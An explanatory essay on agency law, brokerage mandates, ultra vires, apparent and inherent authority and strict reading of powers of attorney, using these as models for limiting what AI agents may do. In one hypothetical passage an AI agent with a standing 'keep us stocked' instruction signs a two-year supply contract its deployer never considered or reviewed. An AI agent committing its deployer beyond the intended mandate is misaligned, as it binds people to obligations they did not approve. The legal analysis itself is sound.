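# Agency, investment mandates and ultra vires as legal models for limiting what AI agents may do

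## Authority, capacity and duty: three ways to limit delegated power

Delegated power is power that one person or firm gives to another to act on its behalf. Savers give it to brokers, shareholders to directors, and shop owners to the managers who order their stock. They want someone else to make decisions but also want to rule some decisions out, and lawyers have several tools for this. Agency law determines how far someone acting for another person can commit them. A discretionary investment mandate is a contract under which a manager invests a client's money, usually within written guidelines. The ultra vires rule (Latin for "beyond the powers") once confined companies to the purposes in their founding documents. All three also matter for AI agents, which are software that plans and takes actions towards a goal for a user, because people can now give software instructions as open-ended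 as any that clients give brokers.

### An order and a standing instruction

A client might tell a broker "buy 100 shares of this company today" or "manage my savings". The first instruction specifies what to buy, how much and when. If the broker buys 200 shares, buys shares in the wrong company or waits until next week, anyone can spot the mistake by comparing the trade with the order. The broker's power under that order ends once they have bought the shares.

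A client who tells a broker to "manage my savings" has named no investment, amount or end date. A broker who put everything into one gold mine, or left it all in cash for ten years, would arguably still be managing the savings. Those choices are ruled out only if the client sets a limit beforehand or a court adds one afterwards.

American courts divide brokers' duties along this contrast. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (E.D. Mich. 1978), the claimant was Sheldon Leib, an accountant who had opened an account with a $30,000 inheritance. In about sixteen months he bought nearly $300,000 of securities, paid over $8,000 in commissions and ended with almost nothing. He argued that his broker should have told him that such heavy trading could not be profitable. He lost because he had approved every trade himself, usually after four or five phone calls a day. The judge held that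 each transaction in an account of that kind is separate. The broker must study a stock before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest and carry out the order promptly, but these duties end when the transaction closes.

In a discretionary account, by contrast, the broker chooses the trades and does not need the customer's permission for each one. Because this power continues between trades, so do the broker's duties. The judge held that the broker must manage the account according to the customer's needs and objectives, follow the market, report completed trades and explain the risks of the whole course of dealing.

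The size of the sums involved does not change a broker's duties. In *Henryk De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co., Inc* (2002), a currency speculator had lost a net $215 million in under five months. A jury awarded him $111.5 million for the brokerage's negligence, largely because it had failed to volunteer warnings and advice. The Second Circuit reversed the award. Because the client directed his own trades, the broker's duties began and ended with each trade, and the extensive advice it had already given did not create a duty to keep advising.

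Regulators add their own limits when a broker has discretion. Under *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, a broker may use discretion only after the customer has authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account. The rule also prohibits trades that are excessive in size or frequency for that customer's resources, and requires a designated person to approve each discretionary order promptly in writing.

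### Principal, agent and mandate

In law, a *principal* is a person or firm for whom another acts. An *agent* is a person who agrees to act for a principal, under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract that the principal must perform. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty, and requires both sides to consent. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense.

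A *mandate* is the task and limits a principal gives to whoever acts for it. It can be as small as an order for 100 shares. A *standing instruction*, such as "manage my savings", stays in force and calls for repeated action without a new request each time.

An open mandate needs much more law than a closed one because it leaves the agent more to decide. The UK Supreme Court explained how this affects an agent's duties in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). Fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp into telling her bank to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have held back the payments if it had reason to suspect fraud. The court disagreed, holding that a bank must carry out a customer's clear and valid order. A duty to use reasonable care and skill arises only where the instruction is unclear or leaves some latitude, for example over the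 method of transfer. Even the order for 100 shares may leave a little latitude, such as when to trade during the day. "Manage my savings" leaves nearly every decision to the broker, so the client can later challenge the broker's judgement on nearly all of them.

People grant such latitude anyway because they cannot foresee what they will need. *Fraud on a Power* (Sales, 2019), a lecture by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes two techniques for arrangements that must last. The drafters can give someone discretion to decide later, or impose a flexible obligation, such as good faith, on how people use their rights. Both bring some uncertainty, which Sales treats as inherent.

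### Three separate questions

Suppose a company exists to run ferries and employs a manager to buy its supplies. The manager may spend up to £10,000 on any one purchase. Three different things can go wrong.

*Capacity* is what a legal person is able in law to do at all. Under the old English rule, a company whose purpose clause (the part of its constitution stating what it exists to do) covered only ferries could not buy a vineyard, however many directors signed. Browne-Wilkinson, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, set out the consequences in the Rolled Steel case of 1986. An act beyond the company's capacity was wholly void, whether or not the other party knew of the limit. Either side might have to return money or property, and the shareholders could not rescue the deal even by a unanimous vote.

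That result is harsh on a seller who did nothing wrong, and Parliament has removed it for ordinary British companies. Under section 39 of the *Companies Act 2006*, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution left it without capacity, though special provisions apply to charities. Capacity still matters for individuals. Under the American Law Institute's statement of the rule, a person can do through an agent only what they would have had the capacity to do directly.

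Now suppose the manager spends £50,000 on an engine. A ferry company has the capacity to buy engines, so the question is whether the manager had *authority*, meaning permission, to buy this one. If not, the company may still have to pay for it, depending on what the seller had reason to believe. The company can then claim its loss from the manager, because an agent owes the principal a duty to act only within the permission given.

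Finally, the manager might spend £9,000 on paint that any competent buyer would have known to be useless in salt water. The company could buy paint and the manager had permission to buy it, so the remaining question is one of *duty*, meaning whether the manager used that permission properly. The contract binds the company, but the company can claim compensation from the manager and take away the manager's power to buy. A principal can generally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after agreeing not to, although the American Law Institute lists exceptions, such as a power given as security for a debt. In a company, shareholders may also be able to get a court order stopping the directors before a deal goes through.

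The boundary between authority and duty is less firm than the ferry example suggests. In the 2015 Eclairs litigation, which Sales discusses, the directors of an oil and gas company had a power to suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who really owned their shares. They used it to help defeat what they saw as a raid on the company. The UK Supreme Court held the restriction invalid because the directors had acted for an improper purpose. A breach of duty can therefore sometimes undo the act itself, as well as expose the actor to a claim. Lord Sumption distinguished excess of power, which means going beyond what the instrument allows, from abuse of power, which means using a power the instrument grants, but for the wrong reason. Sales doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly, because a judge has to read the instrument to work out what the power was for,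 and this doubt seems well founded.

Dishonesty blurs the boundary further. The UK Supreme Court has reasoned that permission to act for someone covers only acting honestly in their interests. A manager who carelessly bought the useless paint had authority but used it badly, whereas one who bought it for a bribe, intending to cheat the company, had no actual authority to buy it.

### Power wider than permission

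The example of the £50,000 engine left open when a principal must honour an act it never permitted. This depends on two kinds of authority.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on what the principal has said or shown to the agent. This can include acts the principal never mentioned. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text for law students, gives the example of someone told to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol at the principal's expense because the journey needs it, but may not sell a house, since no reasonable person would think that was part of delivering a package.

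An agent with *apparent authority* can bind the principal because the principal led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. For example, a café owner's assistant has ordered bread from the same baker every week for a year, and the owner has paid each bill. On Monday the owner tells the assistant to stop. On Tuesday the assistant orders as usual, and the baker, who has heard nothing, delivers. The assistant no longer had actual authority, but the owner must still pay the baker and can then bring a claim against the assistant for disobeying.

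So an agent can bind the principal to acts that the principal has privately forbidden. Even after the principal ends the agent's actual authority, apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* similarly lets someone who deals with a company in good faith treat the directors' power to bind it as free of any limit in its constitution. Without such protections, a baker would have to check the assistant's latest instructions before every delivery, and would soon stop accepting orders placed by assistants.

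But outsiders are protected only if their belief in the agent's authority rests on something the principal said or did, not just on the agent's own assurances. In 2019 the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from a number of other jurisdictions, applied this rule to a director, Mr Joenoes, who had agreed to sell his company's only asset. The buyer had read the company's bye-laws and knew that such a decision belonged to the board, but it took the director's word without seeing a board resolution. The sale would also have repaid Joenoes and a fellow director more than $500,000 that they had little other hope of recovering. The court held that Joenoes had no apparent authority to make the sale because the company had never represented that he could.

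### One request to an AI service, and a standing instruction to an AI agent

A person who asks an AI service for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday is in much the same position as the client who orders 100 shares. The task is narrow and ends with the answer. The user then decides whether to buy a ticket, so a human still takes the step that has legal consequences. This would be true even if the user asked two hundred questions a day, just as constant advice did not change the nature of the currency speculator's account.

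A *deployer* is the person or firm that sets an AI agent to work and gives it instructions. Suppose a deployer connects an AI agent to the office email and a company payment card in January, with the instruction "keep us stocked with supplies and don't overspend". For five months the AI agent orders paper and toner, and the deployer pays the bills. In June a supplier offers 10 per cent off in return for a two-year contract, and the AI agent accepts. The instruction can be read to cover the contract, since a discount is one way of not overspending, or to cover only the purchases an office makes month by month. The deployer didn't consider two-year contracts when giving the instruction and didn't review this one in June.

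The old problem recurs with some of the same details. The deployer wanted to stop making each decision, and so lost the check that a fresh request provides. The supplier can point to five months of paid orders.

The brokerage cases give some reason to doubt that asking the deployer to click "approve" before each purchase turns the standing instruction back into a series of single orders. In *Leib*, the District Court, E.D. Michigan, recognised a hybrid account, in which the customer formally decides but the broker has in fact taken control, and held that the broker then owes the full duties of a discretionary manager. Courts look at the customer's experience, how closely the customer follows the account and how many trades went ahead without prior approval. In one of the precedents, the court found that the broker had control even though the customer, a 77-year-old widow, received a slip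 for every transaction and spoke to her broker several times a week. By analogy, a deployer who clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading may have handed the decision to the agent, even if each purchase is still formally a single request.

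## General and special agents

American lawyers distinguished general agents from special agents to decide how far an outsider could trust an agent. Section 3 of the American Law Institute's first *Restatement of Agency* (1933) defined a *general agent* as one "authorized to conduct a series of transactions involving a continuity of service". A *special agent* conducts a single transaction, or a series without continuity of service. The second Restatement (1958) kept both definitions. Under them, the manager of a shop is a general agent, and an estate agent who has agreed to sell one house is a special agent. The distinction is much like the one between a broker who manages a client's savings and a broker with one order to fill, who owes the client less.

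Scholars, judges and practising lawyers work together to produce Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law. Restatements do not bind courts, but according to Deborah DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, the three Restatements of Agency have helped keep the law similar from state to state. DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, led the drafting of the third.

The definitions depend on continuity of service rather than the number of deals. *Special Agency* (Pollitt, 1932) cites an Arkansas case in which two owners each sent an agent to the same town to sell a carload of apples. The apples flooded the market, so the agents pooled them, left one man to do the work of both and agreed to share the profits. The court classed both as special agents. Selling two carloads must have taken many separate contracts, but each man had a single job that would end when the apples ran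 out.

### Who has to check

Whether an agent was general or special determined whether outsiders had to check the agent's authority before a deal. Georgia wrote the rule into its code in 1863, and it remains in the Georgia Code's *Scope of Agent's Authority; Effect of Private Instructions; Dealing With Special Agent* (2020). A principal's private instructions to a general agent do not affect outsiders who do not know of them, but anyone dealing with a special agent "should examine his authority".

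Suppose a shop owner privately tells the shop's manager to spend no more than $500 with any one supplier, and also asks a neighbour to sell the owner's horse for at least $3,000. If the manager buys $800 of ordinary stock from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the supplier can make the owner pay. If the neighbour agrees to sell the horse for $2,000 to a buyer who didn't ask what price the owner would take, the buyer may have no claim to it.

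Georgia courts treat a lawyer as a special agent who cannot give up a client's property or legal rights without special authority, so the other side has to ask whether the client agreed. In 1913 they classed a man who solicited shipments for a cotton dealer as a general agent, and presumed that he could settle the terms for shipping, storing and selling the cotton. Special agents have some implied power too. Someone appointed to sell one article to one buyer can agree the price, since the appointment would otherwise be meaningless. But in an 1886 case, a man who had permission to sign another person's name to a promissory note for a certain amount signed for more. The court treated this as an act wholly outside his power, rather than a misuse of it.

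Failing to check an agent's limits could be expensive. In a New Jersey case that Pollitt describes, an insurance company's agent signed a $21,881.31 bond guaranteeing a contractor's work on a highway, but his power of attorney (the document appointing him) only covered bonds of up to $15,000. A supplier of materials sued on the bond and lost. The court reasoned that by signing as "Attorney in Fact", the agent had shown that he was a special agent, whose limits outsiders had to find out for themselves. Even Pollitt, who wanted to keep the distinction between general and special agents, thought the court had muddled the law. He preferred the reasoning of New York's highest court in a similar 1928 case, which supported the opposite result.

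### The manager who bought sugar

In August 1928 the drafters of the first Restatement argued about general agents who disobey their principals. DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014) reconstructs the argument from minutes that had belonged to one participant. Floyd Mechem, who led the drafting, had written the leading American treatise on agency. Warren Seavey, one of his advisers, was a younger professor who also specialised in torts, the law of accidents and other civil wrongs.

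They imagined a man who manages a grocery business for its owner. The owner has told him not to buy any sugar. The manager goes to a wholesaler who has never heard of the business, claims authority to buy sugar for the owner, and buys some. Does the owner have to pay?

Mechem answered no, while Seavey and two other advisers answered yes. The Institute's director, William Draper Lewis, was "not prepared to make any answer". DeMott gives no reasons for the answers, although Seavey later recalled that Mechem thought such views interfered with the principal's rights.

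The facts support Mechem's answer more than the vote suggests. The wholesaler knew nothing about the shop until the manager spoke, and so had only an agent's own assurances to rely on, like the buyer who took Mr Joenoes's word. But the owner had made this man the manager of a grocery, and grocers buy sugar. The answer therefore depends on whether giving someone a job counts as telling outsiders what that person may do. Mechem's definition of apparent authority left little room for treating it that way, and the question took most of the century to settle.

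In the drafters' next version of the example, the manager runs the grocery under his own name. The owner is now an *undisclosed principal*, meaning that outsiders do not know the manager is acting for someone else. The owner again forbids him to buy sugar. The manager buys it on credit from a wholesaler who thinks he is the owner, and he never pays for it.

This time Mechem offered no answer, and everyone else, including Lewis, thought that the owner should pay. They disagreed about why. Judge John Beach argued that the owner had represented to people dealing with the manager that the business was the manager's. Judge Marvin Rosenberry argued more broadly that the owner had presented the manager to the world as having all the powers of an owner, including the power to do whatever is usual in running a grocery. Seavey, with two others, pointed to settled cases, and added his own theory that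 whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for the consequences one would expect from running it. He thought the same theory explained why employers pay for injuries that their employees cause at work.

The near-unanimity seems odd at first, because a wholesaler who knows there is an owner can at least claim to have relied on the owner's money. The wholesaler in the second version trusted only the manager, yet gains a second person to sue after discovering the owner.

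### Cigars at the Victoria Hotel

The best-known of the settled cases was *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an English case reported in 1893. A man named Humble had transferred his beerhouse to a firm of brewers and stayed on as their manager. The licence remained in his name, which was also painted over the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and supplied everything else themselves. Over several years he bought other goods, including cigars and Bovril, on credit from Watteau, who had never heard of the brewers. When Watteau found out about them, he sued them, and the county court awarded him £22 12s 6d for the cigars and Bovril.

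On appeal, the brewers' barrister accepted that secret instructions do not protect a principal who has presented someone to the world as an agent. But he argued that the brewers had not presented Humble as their agent, and that Watteau could not have been misled about the extent of an agent's authority when he did not know he was dealing with one.

Mr Justice Wills understood the distinction but rejected it. He held that once the real principal is discovered, that principal is liable for every act "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever the principal and agent had privately agreed. Otherwise any hidden owner could defeat a supplier's claim by revealing a secret limit on the agent's authority. He compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who leaves others to run a firm but remains liable for its ordinary debts despite any private agreement with them.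 A house like the Victoria would usually deal in cigars, so the brewers had to pay.

Lawyers have criticised the decision ever since, and Rogers collects the criticism in *A Case harshly treated?* (2004). Some writers thought that Wills had overlooked earlier cases that went the other way. The English judge Tom Bingham remarked in 1984 that he would be "extremely wary of applying this doctrine, if it exists". In 1990 a Canadian judge, astonished that the case still had influence, said that it was not part of the law of British Columbia. Yet no English court had overruled it when Rogers wrote, and he thought the result was right even if the reasoning was poor.

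The best argument for the result, which Rogers takes from the legal scholar George Cohen, is that a win for the brewers would have made a kind of fraud possible. A hidden owner could hire a manager with no money, have him buy goods on credit, then disown the purchases as unauthorised and secretly share the goods with him. The supplier could sue the manager personally. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) gives the American rule that an agent for an undisclosed principal is normally liable on the contract as if a party to it. But a claim against a penniless manager is worth little. Watteau had given credit to a man who appeared to own a beerhouse, and the brewers had arranged that appearance. On this view, being able to sue the brewers too is less of a windfall for Watteau, because they owned the business that seemed to back Humble's credit.

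### The third bottle

By 1927 Mechem's group had a nickname, "the third bottle", for cases in which courts held a principal liable although the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. In all of them the agent had disobeyed orders. Seavey wanted the Restatement to recognise a separate ground of liability for these cases. Mechem refused, and they were still arguing at their last meeting in October 1928. Mechem died that December and Seavey took over. The Restatement he completed in 1933 made the owner liable in both versions of the sugar problem. Where the owner was known, the supplier also had to have reasonably believed the manager had authority.

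An agent's power to bind the principal without actual or apparent authority had no official name until 1956, when Seavey presented part of the second Restatement to the Institute's members. He had called it "derivative agency power" and asked for a better term. Members suggested "relational power" and "agency power". Philip Mechem, Floyd's son and also a law professor, proposed "anomalous agency power", and Seavey replied, "I know, because you do not like it." They settled on "inherent agency power".

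Section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958, defined inherent agency power as a power that comes "solely from the agency relation" and exists to protect people whom an agent harms or deals with. It distinguished this power from authority, apparent authority and estoppel, which stops someone from denying what they led another person to believe and act on. The definition gave courts little help in deciding where the power ends. The official comments justified it by fairness to outsiders and the convenience of business, which could both support liability in many situations. Other sections were more specific. They made a shop owner, for example, liable for the transactions that usually go with a manager's job, even if the owner had forbidden them.

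The idea behind the doctrine was older than its name and made commercial sense. Judge Learned Hand observed in 1917 that people delegate authority so that outsiders do not have to keep going back to the principal.

### Why the third Restatement dropped it

The third Restatement (2006), for which DeMott was the reporter, abandoned inherent agency power. Her account of the reasons is good, although it is partly a defence of her own work.

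One objection to inherent agency power was that it could bind a principal to an outsider who had reason to doubt the agent's authority. In *Menard v. Dage-MTI*, decided in Indiana in 2000, a company's president had committed it to a contract without authority. The other party knew from earlier dealings that comparable transactions needed specific board approval, and nobody had told it that the president's powers had grown since then. The court still held the company to the contract under that doctrine. DeMott points out that a company in this position would have to keep reminding the people it dealt with that its old restrictions still applied.

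She also objects that the doctrine did not justify making anyone pay. It grouped different kinds of cases together and treated the existence of an agency relationship as the justification. An employer's liability to a pedestrian run over by a delivery driver needs a different reason from a grocer's liability to a wholesaler for sugar ordered by the grocer's manager. The pedestrian did not choose to deal with the driver, whereas the wholesaler chose to deal with the manager and could have asked about the manager's authority first.

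Finally, DeMott argues that inherent agency power had filled a gap the drafters themselves had created. Apparent authority depends on a *manifestation*, the principal's own words or acts. The first two Restatements never defined the term, and in 1956 Seavey resisted treating appointment to a position as enough by itself. The third Restatement defines a manifestation to include conduct, and its comments apply this to placing someone in a job that customarily carries certain powers. On this view, an owner who makes someone manager of a grocery tells outsiders that the manager can buy what grocers buy, so inherent agency power is no longer needed to make the owner pay for the sugar.

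This cannot work for a hidden owner, who has told outsiders nothing. Section 2.06 therefore has a separate rule for undisclosed principals, who cannot rely on instructions that reduce an agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have expected if the principal had been disclosed. Under this rule the hidden grocer must still pay, as the brewers did in *Watteau*.

Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011) criticizes the change and defends inherent agency power on the ground that principals who choose to work through agents, and profit from doing so, should bear the foreseeable costs. In her view, appointing someone to a job is not a "manifestation" in any usual sense of the word. That is a fair point about English, but the owner pays the sugar bill under either theory.

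Crespi (2005), in *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority*, agreed with the abolition but called it an incomplete solution. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and he feared that judges would come to treat unauthorised contracts the same way, even contracts of a kind that nobody would expect the agent to make.

In the Oregon case *Croisant v. Watrud* (1967), a partner who ran an accounting firm's local branch prepared a client's taxes and later agreed to collect payments for her from the sale of a property. The firm had not authorised this or told her that it had, and the court did not find that such work was customary for accountants. It still held the firm liable under section 8A, which it read as covering anything that a client would reasonably believe the partner could do.

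Crespi argued that courts could still reach the same result on other grounds. Once "manifestation" had lost its ordinary meaning, the word itself would not stop judges from broadening it further. They could also turn to estoppel, which the new Restatement kept for cases where a principal carelessly causes an outsider's mistaken belief, or knows of it and does nothing. He thought the accounting firm would probably still lose on this ground, since it had arguably been careless in not reviewing its partner's work. The company in *Menard* might lose too, though he considered that a closer call. He asked the drafters to add comments stating that a job gives an agent only the customary powers of that job.

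Crespi was writing about drafts issued between 2000 and 2004, not the final text, and he admitted that there was little sign of the trend he feared. Steven Fishman's 1987 survey of the cases had found no general increase in the burden on principals, and Crespi knew of no later decision that had openly adopted the employer's rule for contracts. His fear looks exaggerated, but he was right that abolishing the doctrine would not stop judges who sympathise with a misled client from looking for a rule that lets the client win. The third Restatement did change the kind of rule available to them. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the agent has permission, which is hard for an outsider to show if they knew about the restriction.

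### What is left of the distinction

The third Restatement also dropped the formal definitions of general and special agents. Comment d to section 2.01 acknowledges that many cases use the terms, but adds that "[t]he labels matter less than the underlying circumstances that warrant their application". Some drafters of the first Restatement had already questioned the distinction in 1928. Frederick Green, an adviser, thought it was useful only as evidence of the position an agent held, and Judge Beach doubted that there was a real dividing line.

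An article from 1907, which Pollitt quotes at length, argues that the labels add nothing. Every agent has limits, if only those that come with the task, and whether the agent is general or special, a limit binds an outsider only if the outsider knows of it. Dalley makes a similar point about an estate agent and a store manager. Each has the powers that usually go with the work, and the principal should bear the risk of a secret, unusual restriction in both cases. The insurance bond case shows the harm that a label can do. The court looked at how the agent had signed his name instead of asking whether a sensible supplier would expect a limit on a bond of that size.

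The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) states that it completely supersedes the second version. However, the Institute cannot repeal statutes, and seven states, including Georgia, have codified much of agency law. DeMott finds that courts in those states often reach the same results as courts applying the common law.

The labels may matter less, but a continuing appointment still widens what outsiders can reasonably assume, partly because it covers more kinds of deal. Nobody would assume that an estate agent selling one house could also order sugar for the owner. A shop manager can plausibly order sugar, shelving, wrapping paper or a roof repair, because running a shop sometimes requires them.

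A general agent's apparent authority also lasts longer. Georgia's courts have held that people who have dealt with a general agent may assume that the authority continues until they have notice that it has ended. The café owner's baker was in this position on the Tuesday morning. Outsiders can usually assume less about a one-off agent, because they can see when the job ends.

A general agent's authority still has limits. A Georgia court held in 1868 that a dealer who sold goods for their owner was a general agent for that purpose, but could not pledge the goods as security for his own borrowing, because raising money for himself was not part of that business. Similarly, the manager of a grocery could not sell the building merely because he had been buying stock for ten years.

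### Who pays for a secret limit

Suppose the wholesaler in the sugar problem knows who the owner is and that the manager runs the shop, but has not heard about the ban. If the manager orders £2,000 of sugar on credit, the owner must pay for it and is left with unwanted sugar. If the sugar sells for only £1,200, the owner loses £800. They can claim this from the manager, but if he has no money, they bear the loss.

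It is reasonable to put this risk on the owner, who chose the manager, gave him the job and decided on the ban. The wholesaler had no reason to suspect that a grocer might be forbidden to buy sugar. Dalley adds that the danger comes only from unusual restrictions. If the owner had secretly forbidden the manager to sell the building, the limit would have matched what outsiders already assumed. With a secret ban on buying sugar, the manager appears to be allowed to do something he isn't, and the owner bears the risk that he does it.

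The owner can avoid liability for forbidden purchases by giving the manager a narrower job or by telling outsiders about the ban. If the wholesaler had read a letter from the owner stating that the manager may not buy sugar, it would bear the loss, because it could no longer reasonably believe otherwise. Such letters work well with three regular suppliers but badly with three hundred, or with a stranger like the wholesaler in the 1928 problem. English company law once went further and treated outsiders as if they had read a company's public documents, even if they had not.

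The brewers in Stockton also could not warn Watteau about the limits on Humble's authority without revealing that they owned the beerhouse. Humble had been ignoring their instructions for years, but as long as they wanted his name over the door, they depended on him to follow those instructions to protect them from a bill for cigars.

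## How the law reads broad grants of power

Humble knew exactly what the brewers had forbidden him to buy, but an agent told to "manage my savings" must work out what the principal would allow. Under American agency law, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would. Other rules in English, American and French law instead treat general words as excluding certain acts, however broad the words are.

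### Repairing the brakes

A principal can leave much unsaid when asking an agent to do something. In Open Casebook's example, a car owner who asks a friend to repair the brakes does not have to mention the half-inch socket or which way to turn it. The friend can also order brake parts at the owner's expense, because the repair requires them. But the request does not allow the friend to open a research laboratory to develop new braking technology.

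Under section 2.02 of the third Restatement of Agency, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct ask for or imply, and to take actions "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". *Express authority* covers what the principal specifically asked for, and *implied authority* covers what goes with it. Both are actual authority, so the friend has as much right to buy the parts as to fit them.

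An agent who knows what the principal meant by an instruction can rely on that meaning, even if nobody else would read the words that way. A friend who knows that this owner says "the brakes" to mean the front pair can repair just those. Without such knowledge, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

The same test applies to the terms of a contract. In another of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam can sign a purchase agreement, since he cannot easily buy the books without one. But the seller bullied Paul at school and has added a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Adam has no authority to sign that agreement, because no reasonable person would think that an agent hired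 to buy books could give up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. In a real case from 2018, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

An agent's belief that the principal agrees to an act must be reasonable when the agent acts, which may be long after the instruction. Under the American Law Institute's rule, authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a car owner has authorized a friend to buy parts, but another driver wrecks the car before the friend orders them. Once the friend hears about the wreck, the authority to buy the parts ends, even if the owner has said nothing.

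Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so an agent who reasonably misreads an unclear instruction has not broken this duty. The principal therefore bears much of the risk that an unclear instruction will be misread, but the agent is responsible for an unreasonable reading.

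### When the agent should ask

An agent who is unsure can often ask. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that agents sometimes have a duty to seek clarification, but that questions take up the principal's time and can defeat the purpose of delegating. The law has no precise test for when the duty arises, but a related duty gives some help. Agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know the principal would want. A friend who finds that the brake parts cost £80 can simply buy them, but if the repair would cost more than the car is worth, the friend should probably call the owner first.

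The rule is stricter when the agent stands to gain. Suppose the friend also owns a parts shop and wants to supply the parts from it. DeMott uses the agent's duty of loyalty as a benchmark for interpreting instructions, so the friend cannot take the owner's silence about suppliers as permission. The friend needs the owner's consent, and section 8.06 requires the friend to act in good faith, disclose the important facts and deal fairly in obtaining it. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the job.

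Under the last condition, an owner who says "do whatever you think best" has not agreed to buy from the friend's shop. So even American agency law, which usually lets context fill the gaps in an instruction, does not treat general words as permission for self-dealing.

### The strict reading of powers of attorney

A power of attorney appoints an attorney, who need not be a lawyer. Powers of attorney often last for years and use very wide language, but English courts read them strictly.

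The leading case is *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant, Limited v La Banque du Peuple* (1893), a Privy Council appeal from Quebec. The heading of the law report gives the rule as "Power to Borrow must be express". General words about running a business therefore do not authorize an attorney to borrow in the principal's name, even though many businesses borrow. The power to borrow is easy to abuse because a loan puts cash in the attorney's hands and leaves the principal with the debt.

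Strict reading still leaves room for implied authority. *Secretarial practice*, an old manual for company secretaries, cites *Bryant* among its authorities for the rule that general words do not give an attorney "powers at large". Such words do cover unspecified acts that become necessary for the document's purposes. This sounds much like section 2.02, except that the purposes come from the document rather than from everything the agent knows about the principal. The document's opening statements can also narrow the powers that follow. In an 1885 case, a man's power of attorney stated that he was about to return to South Australia and wanted someone to act for him while he was away. The court held that his attorneys could use their powers only during his absence from England.

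In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd*, an attorney had drawn cheques on the principal's bank account to pay his own debts. Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal thought a letter from the principal to his bankers gave the attorney power to do so. In 1929 the House of Lords disagreed. It held that the main object of a power of attorney is to let the attorney manage the principal's affairs, and that an attorney needs a clear power to give away the principal's property.

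*Reckitt* is easy to accept because the attorney gained personally, but *H. Ezekiel vs Carew And Co. Ltd* (1938), from the Calcutta High Court, is harder. David Ezekiel, a merchant, had appointed his nephew Solomon as his attorney in 1929, shortly before leaving for England. Solomon could accept and transfer shares, and do anything he thought "necessary or proper" for David's businesses and affairs. In 1936 a sugar and spirits company in which David held 16,800 shares offered shareholders one new share for every four they owned. Solomon gave up David's right to 4,200 new shares and nominated David's son Herbert to take them. The company refused to issue them to Herbert, who sued for 23,100 rupees, the profit he would have made at the market price.

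Herbert's lawyer argued that Solomon could have accepted the new shares and then transferred them, so he must have been able to reach the same result in one step. This is a good argument, and the judge admitted that the question was difficult, but he held that Solomon had acted without authority. He thought the power was for routine matters, and that Solomon could refer anything exceptional to David, who could deal with it himself or give Solomon special authority. David was by then avoiding criminal charges in India, but the judge doubted that Solomon was unable to contact him.

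By reading the document strictly, the judge had in effect required Solomon to ask for permission. Under section 2.02, Solomon could have tried to show that he reasonably believed his uncle wanted Herbert to have the shares. The Calcutta court instead looked for permission in the document and did not find it.

### Acts that need their own words

Even when a court reads a grant of power strictly, it must still decide which acts the words cover. Legislatures can avoid some of these disputes by listing acts that general words never cover. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that American states can adopt, contains such a list. The Michigan Legislature adopted it in the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), and the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) has nearly the same wording.

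Under section 201, an attorney needs an express grant to make a gift or to create, change or end a trust set up during the principal's lifetime. They also need one to change who will receive assets such as a pension or life insurance payment when the principal dies, or to change survivorship rights, under which one co-owner takes the whole property when another dies. The same rule covers passing on their own authority, giving up the principal's right to a survivor's annuity, and using powers the principal holds for someone else's benefit. States can choose to add refusing an inheritance to the list.

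A document that lets the attorney do "all acts that a principal could do" does not authorize any of these acts. It does give very wide authority over everything else, including the power to sell land, settle lawsuits and hire people. The drafters singled out the listed acts because each could seriously damage the principal's property or plans for it after death.

An attorney who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant cannot use even an express general power to make gifts to give the principal's property to themselves or to someone they must support, unless the document separately permits it. These relatives have more freedom because many principals want them to continue family gifts.

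French law requires express authority for much more. Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces article 1988 as it stood in 1804, and the Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1988 of the French Civil Code* gives the same rule today. A mandate in general terms covers only acts of administration, such as collecting rent and arranging repairs. The agent needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property, or to carry out any other act of ownership. Under article 1989, a power to settle a dispute does not include a power to send it to arbitration. Paul, the book buyer, would have had this further protection in France.

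Article 1155 of the French Civil Code applies a similar rule to representatives in general. It also allows a representative with a specific power to do the acts it names and those incidental to them. An agent told to sell a flat in Lyon could therefore probably advertise it, but one told to "look after my property" could not sell it. Swiss law uses both techniques in one article of the *Code of Obligations* (1911), which authorises the legal acts an agent needs to carry out the job but requires special authority for some others.

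### Passing authority on

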